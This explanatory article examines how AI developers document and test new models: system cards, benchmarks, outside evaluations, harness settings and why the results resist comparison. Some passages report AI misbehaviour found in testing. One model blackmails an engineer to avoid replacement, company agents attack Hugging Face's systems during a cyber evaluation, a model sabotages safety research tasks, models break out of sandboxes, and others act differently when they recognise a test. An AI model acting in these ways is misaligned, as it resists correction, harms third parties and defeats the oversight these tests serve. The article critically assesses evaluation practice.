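# How new AI models are documented and tested for safety, and why the evidence is hard to compare

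## What is published and tested when a model is released

A large language model is a computer system, trained on a very large body of data, that produces text and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer. When a company releases a new one, it usually publishes evidence about what the model can do and what harm it might cause. This evidence includes test scores and documents, some of them book-length, that the company writes about its own model. Outside organisations add their own findings if the company gave them access to the model before release. More evidence emerges once the public can use the model.

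No common rule sets what developers must test, how they must test it, or how they must report the results, although California and the European Union have begun to impose some duties. Anyone comparing two models has to use material that different people produced for different reasons. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 documents from developers, totaling about 476,000 words, and found that companies often test different things or run the same test under different settings.

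### Four sources of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it might consist of several hundred programming problems, each with checks that a correct solution must pass. A tester can give the same tasks to any two models, which makes benchmarks look like the easiest evidence to compare. But a score measures little more than how well a model did on those tasks under the conditions of that run.

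Academics, nonprofits and companies write benchmarks, but the developer often runs them and chooses which scores to advertise. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, features near-perfect scores on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and ExploitBench (attacks on flawed software). Some benchmarks are private, so nobody outside the company can rerun them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes one named CoBench, in which a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that the company's engineers later solved.

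The developer's own documents cover far more than any score, including what the company tested, which protections it added and why it decided to release the model. The developer can also run tests that nobody else can, because it has the versions without protections, the training records and the logs of its own staff's use. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and labelled the results for misbehaviour. But the developer also has the most at stake in the launch, and it chooses the tests, writes them up and decides what to leave out. Anthropic relies partly on internal indicators to judge whether AI is speeding up the company's research, and it redacted many of those indicators from the public version of its latest risk report.

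A third-party evaluation is a test or review by a company, nonprofit, university or government institute other than the developer. It is mainly used to check whether people outside the developer reach a similar judgement. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic printed its findings in the system card. METR had access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible. It ran a small number of tests but relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic gave it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. An outside evaluator chooses its own questions and reaches its own conclusions, but the developer decides who gets access, for how long and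 to what.

Public testing starts when ordinary users and independent researchers get access to the model. They vote on leaderboards, enter public challenges and report flaws. Because nobody designs the effort as a whole, users can find failures that no planned test covered, but it is also hard to know how many people tried something and failed. Most of them work with the finished product and its protections, not the underlying model.

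The developer decides who gets a new model first. *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users. What users find can also inform the company's own testing. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users of earlier models flagged for factual errors, but warns that these hard cases exaggerate the error rate in normal use.

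### Ability, tendency and protection

AI safety tests measure different things, and a good result on one does not show how a model would do on the others. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An alignment evaluation tests what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its user or exceeds its instructions. Testers also try to get past safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse or harm. For example, the developer may train the model to refuse some requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers.

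ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking exercises, has been used to test both what models can do and what they tend to do. In each exercise, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, known as a flag. Anthropic lists ExploitGym among its tests of cyber capability. In the alignment part of the Astra card, OpenAI describes adapting some of the hardest exercises to test whether a model stays within its assigned task. It planted a second flag in the software surrounding the test, outside the assigned target. A well-behaved model should leave that flag alone however often it fails to get the real one. Hacking skill, which raises the score in a capability test, earns no credit here if the model uses it on the wrong target. OpenAI adds that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises, so a clean result is limited evidence about anything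 else. Evaluation awareness is a further difficulty for tests of tendency, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Whether the safeguards were on during a test matters just as much. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) without the classifiers that protect the product, so those results cover only one layer of defence. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems, tested a version with safeguards on, but for a different threat, malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads while it works.

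Anthropic sells one model as two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. They have identical weights (the numbers that training produces), but Fable blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable to see what ordinary users encounter. It describes Mythos in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, so it helps to check which safeguards were active in each test.

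The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its time or attempts. A small change to the harness can change a result substantially. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications and counted unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, produced such outcomes in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI showed it a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 8.0%. For Astra, the policy made much less difference, 3.4% against 3.0%. Users get this policy by default, so it is part of the harness in the test and a safeguard in the product. A reader could fairly quote the figures with or without the policy, as long as they say which.

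Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation produces low scores that look like a lack of ability. Refusals are the clearest example, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology test no matter how much it knows. Anthropic therefore did much of its testing for biological weapons risks on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a copy of the model from partway through training with the harmlessness safeguards removed. Even that copy occasionally refused or underperformed.

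Test results also depend on the tester's skill. When Anthropic asked its in-house science fellows to try designing a harmful agent with the model's help, the fellows found that they had to use their own expertise to frame questions that produced anything useful. Anthropic concedes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is still error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of such systems. A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore means only that these testers could not get it to do so.

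### From product label to system card

The first of these documents, the model card, was much more modest. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018–19). AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared* likens it to a product label. The people who build a model describe its performance, intended uses, limits and ethical considerations for anyone who might use it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed similar documents for datasets, called datasheets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. IBM researchers followed in 2019 with FactSheets, which describe an AI service and its supply chain. Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, made model cards standard practice on its platform.

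The system card extended documentation from the model to the product around it, including its interface, its monitoring and the organisation's safeguards. Fakier, in *System Cards Go Hard*, thinks the first may have been the 2022 card for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, but notes that researchers at Meta were using the term earlier. Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris also proposed an academic version in 2022. OpenAI then published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic took up the practice. By this point the intended readers had changed. *AI Usage Cards* lists regulators and policymakers alongside informed users.

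The cards came to cover more as models advanced. For GPT-4o, whose card Fakier highlights, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers look for problems such as the unauthorised imitation of voices. In the later card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic also reported on how the models tended to behave. One set of scenarios tested whether Opus 4 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and it did so more readily than earlier models.

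Developers wrote safety frameworks to commit themselves publicly to a policy on which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Companies then began using system cards to record whether they judge that a new model has crossed one of their framework's capability thresholds. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under the Californian and European rules.

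Risk reports were introduced later than system cards. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release, but publishes a risk report only at intervals. Each risk report covers all of Anthropic's models, the threats the company considers and the protections against them. The latest appeared in August 2026 and describes the position on 15 July. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains whether and how the new model changes the report's assessment, so someone who reads only the card misses the main assessment. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card posted to the forum LessWrong, therefore refers readers to the risk report as well.

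Today's system cards serve most of these purposes at once. In one document of more than 200 pages, Anthropic tells customers the date at which the model's knowledge ends, explains to regulators and the public why it considers the biological risk acceptable, claims the best results to date on several benchmarks, and discusses the model's welfare. A company writing for so many readers has wide freedom over what to include, which partly explains why two thorough cards can have little in common.

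### Two models from the same week

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Google and Meta also released new models that week. Anyone comparing Fable with Astra has extensive documentation to work from. The inventory below, drawn mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's card, covers the principal documents and the outside tests that the companies describe, but not the results. The outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Three other outside organisations, Frontier Design Group, Dyno Therapeutics and SecureBio, helped to make or run Anthropic's biology tests.

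| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| System card | 3 September 2026; OpenAI revised it on 9, 22 and 29 September | 1 September 2026; the same card covers Mythos 5.1 |
| Short safety summary | Separate web page, plus the opening section of the card | Executive summary at the front of the card |
| Safety framework | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework |
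| Related report | Technical report on the Hugging Face incident | Risk Report of August 2026 (redacted for the public) |
| Outside tests of capability | UK AISI tested monitorability (whether overseers can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning) | METR tested capabilities relevant to automating AI research |
| Outside tests of alignment | UK AISI; Apollo Research | A testing partner reported an incident, which Anthropic describes |
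| Outside tests of safeguards and robustness | Gray Swan, on hidden malicious instructions | External testers, on cyber safeguards and on hidden malicious instructions |
| Tests made or run with partners | ExploitGym, an academic benchmark that OpenAI modified | Frontier Design Group (a planning exercise for biologists); Dyno Therapeutics (design of genetic sequences); SecureBio and others (virology) |
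| Input from the public | Conversations that users of earlier models flagged | Bug bounty for reports of ways round the safeguards |

Several entries listed side by side are not equivalent. The Hugging Face report covers one event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, whereas Anthropic's risk report is a general assessment. The outside testers also asked different questions, so readers cannot use METR's findings on Anthropic's model to answer the questions Apollo Research asked about Astra.

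OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the separate web page in the table, matches the opening section of the card almost word for word. But the card has an extra sentence referring readers to an explanation of what the alignment results can support and how evaluation awareness limits them. Someone who reads only the web page will see the claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, but not the reference to that explanation.

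The documents for both models include results on HealthBench (medical conversations), ExploitBench, ExploitGym and some version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. But most of the comparisons are between models from the same company. OpenAI compares Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic compares its new model mainly with Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5. These comparisons make sense for a company deciding whether its latest model is safer than the last one, but they are much less useful to a buyer choosing between companies.

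Both models already have successors. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI skipped a version, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

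GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both. A buyer in late November would compare these newer models, but the September releases are better to learn from because there has been more time to correct their documents. OpenAI took 19 days to correct the earlier Astra's HealthBench scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted, and the November cards have barely been out that long.

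## Reading a system card

Few people read a whole system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, runs to 319 pages, and even the commentator who gives that count, in a LessWrong post called *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, skipped parts of it. A reader with an hour to spend will learn more by choosing one claim that matters to them and asking five questions about it:

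1. Which version of the model did the developer test, and in what configuration?
2. What did the test measure?
3. What did the developer leave out?
4. What does the developer conclude?
5. Which evidence carries that conclusion?

The tested model often differs slightly from the released one. xAI ran every test for its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a near-final checkpoint, a copy saved shortly before release. METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a system card commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi. Testing a stronger version is the safer mismatch for a capability test, because if that version falls short of a threshold, the released one should too. Findings about behaviour do not carry over as easily to the released model.

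Two products can also share a test result. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for the weights, but Fable 5 did not answer every request itself. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when a filter flagged a request in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. A test of Fable 5 could therefore include results from two models.

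System cards can change after publication, so anyone who quotes one should note the date of their copy. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected several charts that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. It also changed the reported effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

A system card's contents page is the quickest way to see what a developer tested. Omissions are harder to spot, but comparing the card with the company's previous one and a rival's can reveal tests or comparisons that appear in only one of them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complains that Google compared its new model, Argon, with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. He finds this clearest in the results on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. He also criticizes the model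 card's statement that results from red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the model to find its faults) "satisfied required launch thresholds", because readers who don't know the thresholds can learn only that Google found the results acceptable.

The verb in a system card's conclusion can indicate whether the company found a dangerous ability or only took precautions against one. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI said it was "treating" its models as High capability in cybersecurity and biology. For GPT-6.2, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it said it had "determined" that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A company can decide to treat a model as dangerous, and apply safeguards, without having shown that the model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic made this explicit for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It had not determined that the model crossed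 the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stronger protections. OpenAI may not have meant anything by its change of verb, but a reader who lists both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 as having "crossed a threshold" loses a distinction that could matter.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for links between a measured ability and a threshold, the threshold and a safeguard, and the safeguard and the decision to release. An outsider can follow these links in the better documents, but the weaker ones present a polished conclusion without the rule used to reach it.

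A developer's risk estimate can depend on evidence other than test scores. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, but the alignment scores in the system card don't show why. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and it made the full argument in its August risk report.

### Three claims from 2026 documents

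OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that when the company simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The simulation tests a coding agent on the kind of work that OpenAI's own staff give it, so the result may not hold for customers who use Astra for something else. "Half as many" is a ratio, so it would be true whether serious flags fell from two in a hundred tasks to one or from two in ten thousand to one. The claim also leaves out less severe flags. Readers can find the underlying rates in the OpenAI card's section on the simulation, which is about five pages long, before repeating the claim.

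OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and its publicity, as Campsie and colleagues note, calls Astra its "most aligned model". The fall in flags shows only that less misbehaviour was detected, which could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was harder to see. The same summary states that Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to Sol's. This does not prove that the simulation missed anything, but the two findings should be read together.

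Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, has a short passage on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. The company's reasons are that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in its view, disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2.

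The argument for Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's earlier judgment of Mythos 5.1. It is fairly strong if that judgment was correct, but the new tests do little to correct a mistake, because Anthropic uses them mainly to show that little has changed. A careful reader therefore has to read the Mythos 5.1 card too. The summary also gives no score that would have changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the later card for Mythos 5.2. He agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but asks what higher number would have reversed it.

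The tested configuration changes within about a page of the same summary. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and used a helpful-only variant for one test, on planning and running a covert influence campaign. Neither result shows how the product, with its safeguards on, would respond to a malicious request.

Google splits its evidence on Argon between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states findings in two consecutive headings. The first reads, "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." The second says that some components of this research are being automated but humans remain involved.

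Google's conclusion depends mostly on what it means by "significant" and "end-to-end". A company's engineers could write code several times faster while its research as a whole advanced at nearly the old pace, for example because experiments have to wait for computing time. So a reader needs to know how Google measured the whole process and how large a change it would have called significant. Google describes this part as a holistic assessment, which suggests an overall judgement rather than a pass mark on one test. The contents page lists separate passages on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but none within the five pages on AI research. A general passage on outside testing near the start of the report is worth checking before concluding that nobody outside Google examined the question. Google separately lists its key assumptions for the wider assessment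 of loss-of-control risk (the risk that people lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system), and those pages may show what would change its conclusion.

The three companies each set their own question about whether their models speed up AI research, so their answers do not show which model is most useful for it. Google finds no significant acceleration. Anthropic's internal measures for Opus 5.5 do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released model that OpenAI judges to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The answers also depend on where each company sets its threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three, with an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2. He thinks this leaves Anthropic unable to deny with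 confidence that it has reached its threshold. The estimate is so close to two, and its range so wide, that it could support a finding on either side of the threshold.

### How far the documents differ

The collection that Campsie and colleagues assembled in September 2026 gives some idea of the range. The system cards in it average about 30,700 words. Anthropic's are the longest on average, and the Astra card is OpenAI's longest. Some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. (The average presumably covers only some of the 22 documents, since 22 of that length would far exceed the total for the whole collection.)

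System cards also differ in what they cover. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared documents for five leading models of late 2025 in *AI Transparency Atlas*. OpenAI had the most extensive safety evaluations for GPT-5, including attacks by several outside organisations. Anthropic gave the most detail on Claude 4.5 as a working system, including studies of its internal workings and its welfare. Meta covered Llama 4's environmental footprint at length, Google covered training data and sustainability for Gemini 3, and xAI concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks for Grok 4.1. The documents often covered the same subject at very different lengths, which makes the five models hard to compare.

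A short card may also depend on an older one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture, training data and data processing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety approach as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. This avoids repetition, but readers have to work out which older statements still hold.

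Even one company's layout can change within weeks. The assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts on page 71 of the September card for Astra. In the November card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI moved it close to the front, after a safety overview and short sections on training and internal use. The new order probably helps most readers, who now reach the decision before the detail, but it means the two cards can't be compared page by page.

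### Scoring what developers disclose

To measure how much model documentation varies, Mamirov and colleagues collected 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documents for the five leading models. They found 947 different section names. Developers put information about how to use a model under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, though often only superficially. Many cards on Hugging Face describe small models that few people use, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the largest developers do.

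The researchers then built a score out of 100 for how completely a developer documents a model. It has eight weighted sections:

| Section | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risk (weapons, cyber, manipulation, child safety, privacy) | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

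Each section is divided into smaller items. The text mentions 23 items, but the published table lists 36. For each item, a program searches the web for public documents, and three language models independently label the item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The majority label decides the score. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

By this measure xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reach about 80%, and a caption also includes Meta in this group. Most providers score below 60%, though individual scores for the rest appear only in a chart. The 50 models lost the most points for missing information on deceptive behaviour, 148 out of a possible 200 at four points per model. They lost another 124 points for hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 for child safety.

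The score measures disclosure, so a developer that reports in detail how often its model deceives people earns the same four points whether the model does so constantly or almost never. A developer with a safe model and a thin card scores badly. Some of the weights are also odd. Stating how much text a model can handle earns two points, as much as testing it for sycophancy and twice as much as reporting red-teaming results. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies could write their documents to raise the score, and hope that requiring detail will limit this. But they don't report checking the three models' labels against those of human readers, and if a search misses a document, a disclosure in it will look absent.

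xAI shows how much depends on the measure. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with any extensive model card, yet Mamirov and colleagues had already put xAI among the best documented developers in December 2025. xAI had certainly published cards by then. In the one for Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025, xAI reported tests of its potential for abuse, its worrying tendencies and its dual-use abilities. A short card that touches on most of the expected subjects can do well on a checklist and still strike a reader as thin.

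Developers supplied data about themselves for the May 2024 edition of an older project, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index. This can reveal facts that no search would find, but it depends on the developers' cooperation and honesty. The Atlas uses only information that is already public, so it doesn't need their cooperation. A developer could therefore rank high on one project and low on the other.

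### A close comparison of one card

Reading system cards closely can reveal things that no checklist would. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google, and summarised the results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It assessed the documentation, not the models.

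They found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on the company's internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. They found similar practices at the other companies.

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic published poor results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate it. Resistance to prompt injection (hidden malicious instructions) and the handling of self-harm risks had also got worse. On the launch page, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, so a reader who stopped there would have had no reason to suspect the sevenfold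 increase. The launch page and the Institute's finding can both be true, since Anthropic's assessment covers many kinds of misbehaviour and the increase concerns one. The increase is also a ratio, like OpenAI's halved flags, so no one can say how alarming it is without the underlying rates.

Simula also credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compare with competitors' and on contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the training data. However, Anthropic's card left out some details about contamination that its earlier cards had included. The researchers saw comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem industry-wide.

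Another complaint concerned a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. This was probably Anthropic's measure to limit help with developing advanced language models. If so, the criticism fits the card first published on 9 June. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model, and said that these protections were now the same kind as Fable's other protections.

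### Late and missing cards

A developer may also release a model without a system card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limits and to be open about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming", an answer the spokesperson had first given a week earlier.

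Google's card was six pages long when it appeared, and at least one governance expert called its information on safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said a more detailed technical report would follow once it made a final version of the model family fully available.

Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. A footnote in its index, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, similarly explains that Gemini 2.0 Pro came out only as an experimental model. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a final one, and its developer has usually tested it by the time they can use it, as Google said it had in this case. There are good reasons not to write a full report on a version that will change in a month, but a short provisional card would have taken little work.

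Argon is a milder case from 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model on 30 September. At first only a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders could use it, because of its hacking abilities, and Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's safety approach on 13 October, the same date Google's index gives for the model card.

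The index records the date of the latest update, so an earlier version of the card may have existed. If not, Google advertised Argon's benchmark scores for thirteen days before outsiders could read its safety evidence. That would have given the public a one-sided picture, though it would be much less worrying than the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro because the restricted launch let few people use Argon. OpenAI dated its Astra card the day it began its own limited rollout, so a staged launch does not have to delay the documentation.

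### Do different products need different documents?

Developers can fairly defend much of this variety. A minor update does not need 300 pages, and a company that finds a new risk has to invent a test for it before anyone else can adopt one. Campsie and colleagues, who object to the fragmentation, accept that a test used by only one company can still be a good one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information", which is a modest and useful aim. Samadi thinks that several documents can be clearer than one long report if readers have a stable way to navigate them. The danger is that the short card will circulate without the more demanding evidence in the other documents.

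The argument works better for minor models than for flagships. Astra, Fable and Argon compete for much the same work in coding and business, and their developers worry about much the same dangers, so differences between the products cannot explain why one company tests for a doubling of research speed and another for a "significant" change. Even updates can have their own substantial results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update, has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations and alignment. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that developers keep their own formats but all fill in 20 to 30 common fields, which would leave plenty of room for differences.

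The case for long cards is stronger. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, in June 2024, had six pages of assessment, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had more than 200, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Simula could criticise Anthropic for playing down the sevenfold increase only because Anthropic had published it. A six-page card would probably have left it out, and nobody would have complained. If critics treat a company that discloses an embarrassing result more harshly than one that discloses nothing, companies will learn to disclose less.

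But length makes important results harder to find. A regression on page 200 is formally public, yet most customers, journalists and officials will rely on the summary or on someone like Mowshowitz to find it. Without shortening the card, developers could fix much of this by stating beside each main conclusion which model they tested, which result was decisive and what result would have changed their minds.

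## Checking whether two benchmark scores are comparable

In June 2026, the best model on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, including office work, scored 20.6%. In September, OpenAI advertised a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark. Most of that gap comes from differences in how the two testers ran and scored the test, though models also improved over the summer.

The lower score, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, comes from the paper that introduced the benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). OpenAI published the higher score on Astra's launch page.

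| | Claude Opus 4.8: 20.6% | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 108, release of 24 June | Offline subset, release of 8 August |
| Harness | Anthropic's computer-use tool, several actions allowed per step | OpenAI's research environment or its API |
| Effort and budget | Maximum thinking, 500 steps | Best result at any effort setting |
| Scoring rule | Share of tasks completed in full | Average credit per task |
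| Tester | The benchmark's makers | OpenAI |

The two scores differ on every row. The same rows, plus the number of attempts and the sampling error, can serve as a checklist for any other pair. Scores are often published without some of these details, and the Evaluation Cards project has audited these omissions on a large scale.

### Tasks and versions

Two tests with the same name can contain different tasks. The offline part of OSWorld 2.0 has 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents. The other 26 need internet access, and an average score doesn't show whether leaving them out made the test easier. Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in its card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI ignored those scores and compared Astra with a Claude model run under the official settings.

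Corrections also change a test. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the FrontierMath benchmark, whose hardest part is Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. A model's score can rise after such a correction even if the model hasn't improved. When Epoch repaired a faulty grader in January 2026, five model configurations received credit for a problem they had already solved, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

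Many benchmarks also have a public set for practice and a hidden set for official scores. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 but 7.8% in the official results, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

### Harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player needed with the number people needed, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that the player won 62.7% of the games.

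ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published Astra's results under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward from one move to the next and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the oldest part.

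| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost to the nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter harness (cost to the nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

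Astra scored 34 points higher and cost less to run under the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than under the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to maximum.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from OpenAI's own harness, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. It was an easy mistake to make because OpenAI had printed the two numbers side by side. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's harness, but didn't say that Sol had not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

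Smaller differences in test setup matter too. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could take one action per step and 18.2% when it could take several. GPT-5.5, which always took several, completed 13.0%. A tester who limited Opus 4.7 to one action per step would have found the two models nearly level.

### Effort and budget

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it acts. More effort usually helps, but in the Standard column above, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort.

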